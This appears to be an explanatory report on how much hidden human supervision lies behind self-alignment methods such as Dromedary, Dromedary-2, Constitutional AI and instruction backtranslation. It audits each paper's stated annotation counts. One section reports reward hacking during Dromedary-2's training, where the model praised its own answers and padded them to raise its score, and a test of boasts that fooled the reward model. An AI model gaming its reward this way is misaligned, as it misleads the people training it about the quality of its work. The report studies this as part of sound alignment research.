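# Hidden supervision in AI alignment methods that claim to need little human data

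## What is claimed, and where human judgment can enter

Self-alignment is a family of methods for turning a language model into an assistant by training it mostly on answers or judgments that the model itself produces. Several papers on such methods report that they needed a few hundred lines of human writing or fewer, where the usual approach takes tens of thousands of human annotations and sometimes more than a million. The number of human annotations that a paper gives as the total its method needed is its stated count. Hidden supervision is human or proprietary-model input that a method depends on and its stated count omits, whether or not the paper discloses it. (A proprietary model is one, such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Claude, whose weights and training data its developer keeps private.)

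### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with pretraining. They take a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Further training, called post-training, gets the model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the two kinds of model using the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. The post-trained model Tülu 3 405B names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

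Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write demonstrations, each a query with a good answer, and the developer trains the base model to reproduce the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established this approach at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

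The contractors also ranked between four and nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Every pair of ranked answers yields a preference label, a record of which of two answers a person or a model judged better, so each prompt gives 6 to 36 labels. The team used these labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. For a prompt x with preferred answer a and rejected answer b, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where r is the score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher.

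In the reinforcement learning stage, the assistant writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned starting point. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues correctly describe the 31,000 prompts of this last stage as having no human labels, but the contractors' preferences still affect every update through the reward model's scores. The paper describes these as the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

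With AI feedback, a model replaces people at the ranking step and gives the preference labels or scores. The term comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes a method from Anthropic. In this method, a model compares two answers using a principle, a written rule for how the assistant should answer, and its choices become training data for the reward model. The team used roughly ten principles and no human labels for harmfulness, but it kept human labels for helpfulness and started from a model that RLHF had already made helpful.

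Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, later found AI feedback comparable to human feedback on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue. AI feedback also improved on a fine-tuned baseline when the labeling model was the same checkpoint that training started from. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, the method replaces the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that a model does, and any bias in the substitute can carry over into the assistant. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse.

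In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Alpaca, an open assistant from 2023, learned from 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) object in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* that such models inherit their teacher's dependence on extensive human supervision. The objection is fair, and it is the simplest form of the argument about hidden supervision. This report later examines the same researchers' counts of the human supervision in their own method.

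Self-alignment is meant to reduce the need for human data by letting the model under training act as its own teacher. Uses of the word "self" vary in how much outside help they allow. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without ongoing human annotation, and it explicitly allows teacher models, verifiers and reward models inside the loop. Under that definition, a method can be fully automatic and still depend on a great deal of earlier human work.

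### Why developers want fewer annotations

The most obvious reason to use less human data is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a leading model costs less than one cent. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) repeats an outside estimate that Meta spent around $8 million on preference data for LLaMA-2-Chat. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons, so each would have cost between $5 and $6, which is consistent with Lambert's range. Bai and colleagues also wanted to save time by changing a model's objective without waiting for a new round of labels. They also pointed out that anyone can read ten principles, but nobody can summarize the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.

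Human labels are also inconsistent. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, selected by a screening test and trained for the work, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured annotators' consistency with themselves, using pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored in two public datasets. It counted a pair as inconsistent when the preferences differed by 15 points or more, and found that such inconsistency was routine for the typical annotator, not limited to a careless few. Labels are harder to predict when the answers are close. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted its annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

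A more ambitious reason is that people cannot check some of what models produce, so their labels may reward answers that merely look right. Bai and colleagues gave this as a motive in 2022, and it has since become more prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, starts from the premise that good human supervision of superhuman abilities is difficult or impossible to get. Its procedure fine-tunes a base model on labels that the model generated itself. On three tasks (checking solutions to math problems, judging truthfulness and comparing assistants' answers), this matched training on reference labels and beat training on crowdsourced ones. An assistant trained this way performed as well on average as one trained on production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding.

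Human data is still in use. According to Lambert, model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and they pay people to write prompts and work on the hardest tasks.

### The headline figures

The clearest claims of needing little human data concern two models built by overlapping teams at Carnegie Mellon University, IBM and the University of Massachusetts. Sun and colleagues report that Dromedary, built on Meta's LLaMA-65b base model, needed "fewer than 300 lines of human annotations", consisting of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 exemplars. An exemplar is a worked example of a query and a good answer, placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. The paper compares this with 77,000 annotations for OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues).

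*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists the human input to Dromedary-2, Dromedary's successor, as 6 exemplars and 31 principles. For LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's own assistant built on the same 70-billion-parameter base model, it lists 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference labels. It reports that Dromedary-2 scored higher on a test graded by GPT-4. If these figures mean what they seem to, the exemplars and principles replaced nearly one and a half million human judgments.

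The larger numbers are also incomplete. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model, shows that they cover only the data Meta commissioned. Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data before collecting its own. It also used public preference datasets, which bring the total number of comparisons it lists to 2,919,326. Leaving public data out of a headline count is therefore not unique to self-alignment, and correcting only one side of the comparison would also be misleading.

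### One query, seven entry points

Suppose a self-alignment pipeline contains the query "Who won the 2026 World Cup?" and the base model's training text ends in 2021. A good assistant should admit that it cannot know. Human judgment can influence the final model's answer by seven routes, and a method's stated count of human data may include any of them or none.

The base model has already learned from its *pretraining text*. People wrote most of that text, including countless questions with answers, corrections and admissions of ignorance, and without it the model would have nothing to draw on. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper on methods that train models on their own labels, classifies the self-training step as unsupervised but the full pipeline, including pretraining, as semi-supervised. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*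 (2025) estimates, on deliberately low assumptions about wages and writing speed, that producing the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

The question about the World Cup also had to come from somewhere, in this case a *prompt pool*, which is a collection of user queries, without answers, on which a model is trained. Annotators may have written the queries, customers may have typed them into an earlier product, or a model may have generated them from human examples. Papers often do not count prompts as annotations, but the pool determines which situations the assistant practices on. An assistant that never meets a question about recent events in training gets no practice at declining one. For Constitutional AI, crowdworkers had written the prompts while trying to provoke harmful answers, which takes skill.

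Next, the pipeline places the query beneath a handful of *exemplars*. One of Dromedary's, which matches this case almost exactly, asks who the president of the United States is in 2025. It then gives written-out "internal thoughts", which note that the model's knowledge ends in 2021 and name the rules that apply. The sample answer declines to predict, says who was president in 2021 and advises the user to check a current source. A base model that continues this pattern will probably treat the World Cup query the same way. The exemplar counts as one item, though it conveys a format, a tone, a way of reasoning and a policy on uncertainty.

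The *principles* are more general than the exemplars; one might be that the assistant should admit when its knowledge is out of date. Principles are short, but choosing them takes experience of how assistants fail. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and later teams could borrow from the result. Counting only the finished principles misses the earlier drafts and anything borrowed from other teams.

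The model now answers, and the developer fine-tunes it on many such answers with the principles and exemplars removed, so that it behaves the same way without them. Some pipelines stop there, while others go on to reinforcement learning, where a *reward model* scores new answers to the World Cup question. The labels used to train the reward model may come from the language model itself. They may also come partly from people, as in Constitutional AI, or from a public dataset of human preferences that the developer used for the reward model's initial training.

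Then the developers read what the model writes. If it declines the World Cup question but lectures the user for three paragraphs, they will add a rule, reword an exemplar or insert another training stage. These *revisions after inspecting outputs* are human feedback in the ordinary sense, and Sun and colleagues describe making them for both Dromedary models. They are hard to count because only the improved text survives. A footnote by Ouyang and colleagues shows how much effort can go into a few lines. Two of them competed to find a good prompt for GPT-3, and each spent an hour with the model to produce two candidates. The prompt that earned the highest score from the reward model won, and a count of the finished product would include only that one.

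*Evaluation* comes last, but it affects every earlier stage because developers keep the versions that score well. The graders may be people or an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. GPT-4, a common judge, was itself trained with RLHF. When developers use its scores to choose a set of principles or a checkpoint, its preferences shape the assistant even if none of its text enters the training data.

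### Three questions about an uncounted input

A paper's claim can still be true even if its stated count omits some human input. Arguments on this subject tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence.

Anyone can check whether a paper's count of human annotations is complete by comparing it with the paper's description of its data, its appendices and its released code. The answer depends partly on convention, such as whether a prompt without an answer is an annotation.

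Only an experiment can show whether a method would work without an uncounted input. Someone has to remove the input, or replace it with one that takes less human work, and train the model again. A pool of 10,000 real user queries may be missing from the count and still turn out to be unnecessary, because queries the model generates work just as well. A method may also depend on the wording of two exemplars even though its count is complete and tiny. Strictly speaking, an uncounted input is hidden supervision only if the method depends on it, so it is only a possible case until someone runs the experiment.

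Whether an omitted source of human judgment matters can depend on the conclusion drawn, as with pretraining text. Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat share a base model, so its pretraining text cannot explain why one project commissioned fewer annotations than the other, and a developer planning a budget can ignore it. But it does matter to someone who concludes that models could align themselves on tasks beyond human ability. The pretraining text may contain no good human examples of those tasks, so success on ordinary questions, for which it contains millions, is weak evidence.

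"Hidden" here means absent from the headline number and does not imply deceit. Most of these inputs appear in the papers, often under their own headings. Sun and colleagues list the datasets that supplied Dromedary-2's prompts and preference data, and Bai and colleagues say in their introduction that they kept human labels for helpfulness. The problem arises when other writers repeat the headline number without mentioning these inputs.

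## What went into Dromedary and Dromedary-2

The best-known claims to need little human data concern the two Dromedary models, whose papers give enough detail to check the counts item by item. Sun and colleagues put Dromedary's human input at fewer than 300 lines, and the items they list add up to 216. IBM Research repeats the claim and the list on its project page. The Dromedary paper describes several other inputs, mostly in its appendices, that the total leaves out.

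| Input to Dromedary | Amount | In the stated count? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts from Self-Instruct, an earlier project | 175 | Yes |
| Seed prompts on questions that assistants tend to get wrong | 20 | Yes |
| Principles | 16 | Yes |
| Exemplars | 5 | Yes |
| Templates for generating topics and queries | 2 | No |
| Filtering of the generated data | Removed 29% | No |
| Question-and-answer pairs about the assistant's identity | 910 | No |
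| Prompt for longer answers | 1 | No |

### Queries from the base model

Sun and colleagues used Dromedary's own base model, LLaMA-65b, to generate 267,597 training queries with Self-Instruct, a method that another team published in 2022. Self-Instruct starts with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. In each round, the model generates new tasks from examples in the pool, a filter removes poor or repetitive ones, and the rest join the pool.

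They also wrote 20 more seed prompts to elicit queries that a model without internet access cannot answer or is likely to get wrong. Each consists of a topic, a question type and a question. One has the topic "World Cup", the type "questions that require knowledge of current events" and a question about who won the recent tournament. Others ask about the weather in New York, the 2028 presidential election and the publications of Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author. LLaMA then proposed new topics for each type and new questions for each topic, which produced another 99,121 queries. The two prompt templates used for this borrow some wording from Alpaca.

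The 20 extra prompts make up about a tenth of the seeds, but after filtering they account for 67,250 of the 258,878 query-answer pairs in the training set, or 26%. Queries from the 175 general seeds mostly triggered the principles on reasoning, step-by-step explanation and creative writing, while those from the 20 extra seeds more often triggered the principles on reciting knowledge and balancing perspectives. Some lines in the stated count therefore have much more influence than others. The 20 prompts also reflect knowledge of how chatbots fail, which a team with no experience of chatbots would have had to acquire.

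### The principles and exemplars

Sun and colleagues brainstormed the 16 principles themselves. They say they were inspired by Constitutional AI, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, and research papers showing that models do better when they reason step by step or recite relevant knowledge first. The principles therefore partly reflect the experience of companies that had already built assistants. The researchers call the design exploratory and leave experiments that add or remove individual principles to future work, so it is unclear from the paper which of the 16 the method needs.

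The five exemplars are short conversations with six substantive answers in total, because one user asks a follow-up question. In three of them, the assistant begins an answer with "As an AI language model", and in the one about the president in 2025, it adds that its knowledge stops in September 2021.

That date does not match LLaMA's training data, which included web pages from 2017 to 2020 and Wikipedia text from June to August 2022, according to Meta's paper on the model. It does match the September 2021 cutoff that OpenAI gave for ChatGPT at the time. Vicuna, which another team built by training LLaMA on conversations with ChatGPT, also gave 2021 as the limit of its knowledge when asked about the weather, in an answer that Sun and colleagues reproduce. For Dromedary-2, the researchers changed the date in the exemplar to September 2022, the cutoff Meta gives for Llama 2's pretraining data.

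No source establishes that ChatGPT wrote the exemplars. Sun and colleagues write that "we annotate" the "internal thoughts" that precede each answer. According to the project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Dromedary* page, a folder of prompts contains all the human annotations. A more cautious reading is that the researchers had ChatGPT's manner in mind when they wrote or edited the answers. In that case, a proprietary model influenced the house style through a few sentences, a much weaker dependence than training on its outputs.

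Those few sentences visibly affected the trained model. One exemplar answers a question about alpacas with "According to my knowledge from Wikipedia, here is what I know", following a principle that the assistant should recite from sources such as Wikipedia. The researchers later noticed that their model sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without addressing the question. When they asked the finished Dromedary about today's weather in New York, it began "Here is what I know about the weather in New York today" and went on to discuss the city's population.

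The same failures show the limits of exemplars. In another of the five conversations, the user asks "what is the weather?" and the assistant explains that it has no real-time data. In a third, the user asks who Zhiqing Sun is, and the assistant admits that it does not know and requests more context. When asked the same question after training, Dromedary described a computer scientist born in 1966 who taught at Santa Cruz. Sun and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases do not show how often such answers occur, but they do show that the model can reproduce a phrase from an exemplar without following the policy behind it.

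### What Dromedary's count omits

Sun and colleagues generated 366,718 queries and kept 258,878 query-answer pairs after removing what they call low-quality responses. That is too many answers to read by hand, so presumably a program filtered them using rules that someone had written. Such rules take little effort to write, but they depend on a human judgment about what a good answer looks like, and here they removed more than a quarter of the data.

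The researchers then added 910 question-and-answer pairs from the Vicuna project, which they had modified so that the assistant would identify itself correctly. This is the largest omission by number of items, more than four times the stated total. It is probably minor in substance, because pairs about a model's name and maker are likely to repeat one another and would teach the model little about handling other queries. Still, the pairs are complete demonstrations, and LLaMA did not write their answers.

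The prompt for longer answers matters more. Early tests showed that the model's replies were too short, so the researchers wrote a description of "Dromedary (extensive)", a version of the assistant that specializes in detailed, well-organized responses, and added a two-paragraph sample self-introduction. The sample repeats several of the principles almost word for word, including the one about "rigorous, intelligent, and defensible" reasoning. The earlier fine-tuning was supposed to let the model do without the principles, but this prompt put some of them back. The researchers then trained the final Dromedary on 358,777 long answers, all of which the model generated with about a page of these hand-written instructions in its prompt.

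Dromedary's stated count is incomplete, but the claim that people had to write little for the project still holds. Adding the 910 pairs to the 216 counted items gives 1,126, and the templates and the prompt for longer answers add only a few more. The total is still less than 2% of the 77,000 annotations that the paper attributes to InstructGPT.

### Human queries in Dromedary-2

Dromedary-2 used far more human data than Dromedary, although its reported count is even smaller. In their main comparison, Sun and colleagues list 6 demonstrations and no preference annotations for it, and they also report 31 principles in the text.

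| Input to Dromedary-2 | Amount | In the stated count? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | 6 | Yes |
| Principles for writing answers | 17 | Yes, in the text |
| Principles for scoring answers during reinforcement learning | 14 | Yes, in the text |
| Principles for labeling preferences, with a negated form of each | 20 | No |
| Principles against reward hacking | 3 | No |
| Queries from ShareGPT | 90,000 | No |
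| Queries from OpenOrca | 40,000 | No |
| Queries from Dolly | 10,000 | No |
| Queries from OpenAssistant | 10,000 | No |
| Problems from the MATH dataset | 7,500 | No |
| Preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 160,000 | No |
| Preference pairs from Stanford SHP | 160,000 | No |
| Bonuses for length and language | 2 | No |

The biggest change came at the start of the pipeline. According to the copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, the team replaced the query-generation stage with "diverse user prompts" from four public collections. The ShareGPT queries come from a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the Dolly queries, and more than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant. The OpenOrca queries come from T0 and FLAN, two collections that turn existing language-processing datasets into instructions. For reinforcement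 learning, the team reused all 150,000 queries and added the math problems.

The researchers kept only the user's first query from each conversation, so ChatGPT's replies did not enter the training data by this route. The 90,000 ShareGPT queries still show what people ask a capable chatbot, at least in conversations they think worth posting. OpenAI had to pay contractors to write the prompts for its first InstructGPT models, because customers seldom sent instructions of that kind to GPT-3. By 2023, ChatGPT's users had produced such a collection in the course of using the chatbot.

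Dromedary-2 may not have needed a large pool of human-written queries, since the first Dromedary became a working assistant by learning from queries that its base model generated. But Dromedary-2 also had a newer base model and better exemplars, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the effect of the queries. Sun and colleagues do not report training Dromedary-2 on generated queries.

The researchers also rewrote the existing exemplars' answers, translated one into Chinese and added a sixth exemplar, which gives eight ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday party. They describe all six as manually crafted, but they state in an appendix that they took the sixth directly from FastChat, the Vicuna project's software. The appendix doesn't identify who or what wrote it. They wanted an example that opens with an overview, moves on to specifics and closes with a summary. For this style they cite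 a study of open models that imitate proprietary ones, which suggests that they were again looking at commercial chatbots.

With the revised prompt, Dromedary-2 no longer needed the separate stage for longer answers. A handful of rewritten examples replaced the 358,777 additional training answers that the first Dromedary had needed for that stage. The new base model may be part of the reason, since Llama 2 can read longer prompts. Even so, the change suggests that counting an exemplar as a single annotation understates its influence.

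### Borrowed preferences in the reward model

SALMON, the method behind Dromedary-2's reinforcement learning stage, uses a reward model that takes a list of principles as input along with the query and the answer, so developers can change what it rewards by editing the list. To train the reward model, Sun and colleagues had the self-aligned model write two answers to each of about 9,800 OpenAssistant queries. The same model then chose the answer that better followed each principle. The score for each principle was the log-probability of choosing answer A minus that of choosing answer B, averaged over both orders of presentation.

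Each training item combines several principles, some of them negated, and the principle on which the two answers' scores differ most decides the label. In the paper's example, answer A scores 2 for concision, 3 for ethics and 6 for specificity, while answer B scores 1, 5 and 5. If the item negates the ethics principle, B's 2-point lead on ethics becomes a 2-point lead for A. This is wider than A's 1-point leads on concision and specificity, so the label favors A.

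No person compares answers at this stage, which is why the table shows zero. But people wrote more principles than the 31 the paper counts, which are 17 for writing answers and 14 for reinforcement learning. The labeling stage has its own list of 10, of which 5 repeat the wording of principles on the reinforcement learning list, and each of the 10 also has a negated form. Counting these and the three principles added later against reward hacking, there are 49 distinct rules. The correction is small, since 49 rules are hardly more work than 31.

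The larger correction is that, before the reward model saw any of these labels, the researchers trained it on 320,000 existing preference pairs. Half were human preferences from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected for its own assistant. The other half came from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which the researchers call "synthetic". Its labels are based on Reddit users' votes on replies to one another's posts. "Synthetic" may mean that nobody was asked to compare two answers, but the judgments are human.

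An appendix reports how often each model agreed with the human choice on test pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, where guessing would score 50%. These figures give some idea of what the borrowed preferences contributed.

| Judge | Helpful pairs (%) | Harmless pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-aligned model, asked for the more helpful answer | 68.4 | 44.2 |
| Self-aligned model, asked for the more harmless answer | 67.2 | 54.3 |
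| Reward model after pretraining on existing preferences | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| Finished reward model with helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 |
| Finished reward model with safety principles | 59.2 | 71.2 |
| Meta's helpfulness reward model for LLaMA-2-Chat | 72.0 | 71.0 |

The 44.2% comes from asking the model for the more helpful answer. When a user requests something dangerous, that answer is often the harmful one, so the model's choice should often disagree with the label. The fairer starting point is 54.3%, which the same model scored when asked for the more harmless answer, but that is barely better than guessing. After pretraining on existing preferences, the reward model reached 70.3%. Training on the model's own labels then raised the best harmlessness score by only 0.9 points. For helpfulness, the corresponding gains were 3.4 points from pretraining and 0.3 points from the model's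 own labels.

Sun and colleagues point out that their reward model is competitive with Meta's, which was trained on preferences Meta had collected itself. That is correct, but their model had nearly all of its accuracy before it was trained on the self-generated labels. Two features of the test weaken the inference that human preferences were essential. The test pairs come from HH-RLHF, which also supplied half the pretraining pairs, so the test favors any model trained on that dataset. Also, the self-aligned model only answered a question in a prompt, and a reward model trained on its labels might have done better than it did.

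Training the reward model on self-generated labels alone and repeating the reinforcement learning would settle the matter, but Sun and colleagues report no such experiment. The nearest evidence is Dromedary-2's score before reinforcement learning, when no reward model had yet influenced it. On MT-Bench, a test graded by GPT-4, it scored 6.91, compared with 6.88 for LLaMA-2-Chat and 7.37 for the finished Dromedary-2. If the grades are sound, Dromedary-2 matched LLaMA-2-Chat without the borrowed preferences, which can explain at most the last 0.46 points of its score.

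### Corrections during reinforcement learning

During early runs, Sun and colleagues' model raised its reward without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. It offered general advice instead of concrete solutions, praised its own answers, and appended needless lessons, such as a second worked example after a math problem. The researchers wrote one principle against each behavior. In conventional RLHF, developers deal with such behavior by collecting new preference labels, which both Anthropic and Meta did weekly.

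The researchers tested the principle against self-praise by inserting a boast into the helpfulness pairs, claiming that the response "perfectly engages with the instruction". With its ordinary helpfulness principles, the reward model's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 17.3%. With the new principles, including one against the AI commenting on its own response, it scored 89.8%. This is good evidence for the method's main practical advantage, since three sentences replaced repeated rounds of labeling. But those sentences are also human feedback on outputs, because somebody had to read the answers and recognize the pattern.

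The researchers also found that their self-aligned model sometimes failed to recognize the more helpful of two answers, so they added two bonuses to the reward that don't depend on the model's judgment. One goes to answers in the same language as the query, which an automatic tool checks. The other is the answer's length in tokens divided by 1,024, then multiplied by 5 for general questions and by −2 for reasoning questions.

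For a general question, a 600-token answer therefore gains almost 2 points over a 200-token one. If the reward model's scores kept their training scale, that gain is equivalent to being 88% sure that the longer answer is better. The researchers justify the bonus by citing findings that both users and RLHF-trained assistants prefer longer answers. In effect, they turned a result from other people's preference data into a single number that affected every reward but is not included in the stated count.

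They also applied principles about consistent reasoning more often to reasoning queries, and principles about ethics more often to queries that try to provoke harmful answers. They found that results were usually best after 100 to 200 training steps, which someone must have learned by comparing versions of the model.

### Whether the counting rule is consistent

The two papers omit queries and existing data from the counts for some models but not others. Comparing the counts might be fair if the papers omitted them for every model.

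Sun and colleagues attribute 77,000 annotations to InstructGPT, which matches the sum of OpenAI's three sets of prompts: about 13,000 with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings and 31,000 unlabeled ones for reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues therefore appear to count a prompt without an answer as an annotation. They also count Dromedary's 195 seed prompts this way, including the 175 that another team had written and published.

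In the SALMON paper, Sun and colleagues list only 12,725 demonstrations and 33,207 preference annotations for InstructGPT. They leave out unlabeled queries for both InstructGPT and Dromedary-2, which is legitimate and consistent within that table. But readers cannot compare Dromedary's "fewer than 300 lines" with Dromedary-2's "6 demonstrations" and conclude that the second model needed less. Under the earlier rule, which counted unlabeled queries, Dromedary-2's total would be about 157,500, roughly twice InstructGPT's 77,000. That total could overstate the human input, because a single template may have produced thousands of the OpenOrca queries.

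Vicuna is a useful test case because, like Dromedary-2, it drew on ShareGPT. The Dromedary paper counts Vicuna's 70,000 ShareGPT conversations as annotations, with users and ChatGPT as the source. A table in the SALMON paper lists 140,000 labeled examples for a later version of Vicuna but only 6 for Dromedary-2, which had used 90,000 ShareGPT queries. The difference is defensible because Vicuna learned to reproduce ChatGPT's answers, while Dromedary-2 never saw them. But the table must then be based on counting answers and leaving out queries, and the 77,000 came from a different rule.

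Some inconsistencies hurt the Dromedary models' rivals less than one might expect, and at least one favors a rival. The 33,207 preference annotations for InstructGPT are prompts, each with a ranking of four to nine answers, which would amount to between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The 1,418,091 for LLaMA-2-Chat, in the same column, are already pairs. This mismatch makes InstructGPT appear to have used far less preference data, relative to LLaMA-2-Chat, than it did.

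The SALMON paper is more even-handed with existing preference data, which it omits for both Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat, leaving zero pairs against 1.4 million. Including that data gives 320,000 pairs for Dromedary-2 and the 2,919,326 that Meta lists for LLaMA-2-Chat, a ratio of about one to nine. This is still a considerable saving, but it supports a claim to need less preference data rather than none.

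### The researchers' case for their count

Sun and colleagues have a reasonable defense of the smaller numbers. They describe their training data as "prompt datasets" without demonstrations, and a query alone does not show a model how to answer. Writing a good answer usually takes longer than asking a question, and the answer conveys the developer's standards. On this view, only the six exemplars count as demonstrations, because only they give the model responses to copy that it did not write. This description fits the query collections well but not the preference data, in which every item consists of two answers and a judgment between them.

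They can also argue that the data already existed. They cite LLaMA-2-Chat as their precedent for using public preference datasets, and a team that downloads HH-RLHF pays nothing for new labels, which is what matters to a developer with a limited budget. The argument is weaker for claims about what kinds of supervision alignment requires, because a public dataset contains as much human judgment as a private one. It also departs from the first paper, which counted the 175 seed prompts from Self-Instruct although they were free to download.

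The strongest point in favor of the Dromedary models is that no previously aligned model wrote their training answers. Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, whereas LLaMA and Llama 2 generated nearly all of the Dromedary models' training answers. The known exceptions are the 910 identity pairs, which did not come from LLaMA, and possibly the birthday exemplar. Together they are far fewer than the 52,000 examples used to distill Alpaca.

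The SALMON paper goes further, offering "a definitive confirmation" that AI feedback can fully replace human feedback in aligning a model from scratch. It also criticizes earlier methods, including Constitutional AI, for starting from models already trained with RLHF and so inheriting a dependence on human preferences. Dromedary-2 doesn't start from such a model, but its reward model was first trained on 160,000 of Anthropic's human preference pairs and another 160,000 from Reddit, so by the paper's own standard it also inherits a dependence on human preferences.

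## What went into other methods that reduce human labels

Like Constitutional AI, some other methods start from a model already trained on human preferences. The same item-by-item check is possible for Constitutional AI and four other methods: instruction backtranslation, Self-Rewarding Language Models, Magpie and SIGMA. In each, a model does work that people used to do, and the uncounted input enters at a different place.

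### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues claim to have used no human labels for harmfulness, and the data they describe support this. In their abstract, they go further and describe a list of principles as the only human oversight, which is true of harmlessness but not of the assistant as a whole.

The supervised stage began with an assistant that the team had trained by RLHF on helpfulness alone. The team gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and it usually complied. They then asked it to criticize its answer under one of 16 principles and rewrite it, and repeated this four times. They fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, so the new assistant learned from the RLHF model's writing without inheriting its weights. To keep the new assistant helpful, the team also trained it on the RLHF model's ordinary answers,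 two for each of 135,296 prompts written by crowdworkers.

In the reinforcement learning stage, a base model used another set of 16 principles to compare pairs of answers, producing 182,831 preference labels for harmlessness. The team mixed these with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so people supplied 43% of the labels used to train the reward model. These helpfulness labels are the largest human input not covered by the headline claim. The assistant that wrote the revisions had also been trained on human helpfulness labels.

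Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harm, and a base model generated another 140,335 from examples. For reinforcement learning, the team added nearly a million more generated prompts, some meant to provoke harm and others to elicit helpful answers. The team also added hand-written examples to the pipeline because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

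Bai and colleagues did use human judgments of harm to evaluate the design. They tested whether more principles, more revisions or a separate critique step helped by scoring the revisions with reward models trained only on human feedback, including feedback on harmlessness. They also reworded principles after seeing the assistant become accusatory or fall back on stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

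*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and use alignment data, notes that Anthropic first trained its earlier reward models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using community votes as the signal. Bai and colleagues say they followed the earlier process, which suggests that these votes contributed in addition to the helpfulness labels.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human harmlessness labels, which is the main evidence that AI feedback can replace such labels. But the comparison somewhat favors the new method. When the human labels were collected, workers simply chose the more harmless answer, which often rewarded evasion. For the final comparison, the team told workers to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained the objection. Some of the advantage may therefore come from these better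 instructions, which the team could also have used to collect new human labels.

### Instruction backtranslation

Most self-alignment methods have the model write the answers. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from Meta in which the model instead writes queries for answers that people had already published on the web.

The team that built the assistant Humpback began with 3,200 query-answer pairs from OpenAssistant, the volunteer project that also supplied queries for Dromedary-2. They used these pairs to fine-tune one copy of the base model LLaMA to answer queries and another to predict the query from an answer. The second model wrote a query for each of 502,133 passages from ClueWeb, a collection of web pages, and the first scored each resulting pair on a five-point scale. The team then trained an improved model on the best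 pairs and used it to score every pair again. The final training set combined the 3,200 original pairs with 41,821 that scored at least 4.5.

Li and colleagues' results table lists 3,000 annotated examples for Humpback, out of 45,000 in total. The answers in the other 42,000 are web passages, which people also wrote. At the average lengths the paper reports, these passages contain about 70 million characters, 20 times as much text as the answers in the annotated examples. They state this plainly and correctly call the web text unlabeled, since the people who wrote it were not annotating anything. The count of 3,000 fairly measures annotation effort but greatly understates how much human writing the model learned to imitate.

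Training on unselected pairs made from web text failed to improve the model and sometimes made it worse. Selected pairs did help, and more of them helped more, but alone they did no better than the OpenAssistant examples alone. Training on both worked better than training on either. Li and colleagues suggest that the OpenAssistant answers resemble what an assistant should write, while the web passages widen the range of topics and styles.

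The count of 3,200 examples also leaves out the preference judgments behind them. OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked competing answers, and the team took only those ranked best. A hand-written prompt then set the standard for scoring the web passages. Under it, a helpful answer that reads like a blog post or other personal writing gets 3 points, and only answers written from an AI assistant's perspective can get 4 or 5.

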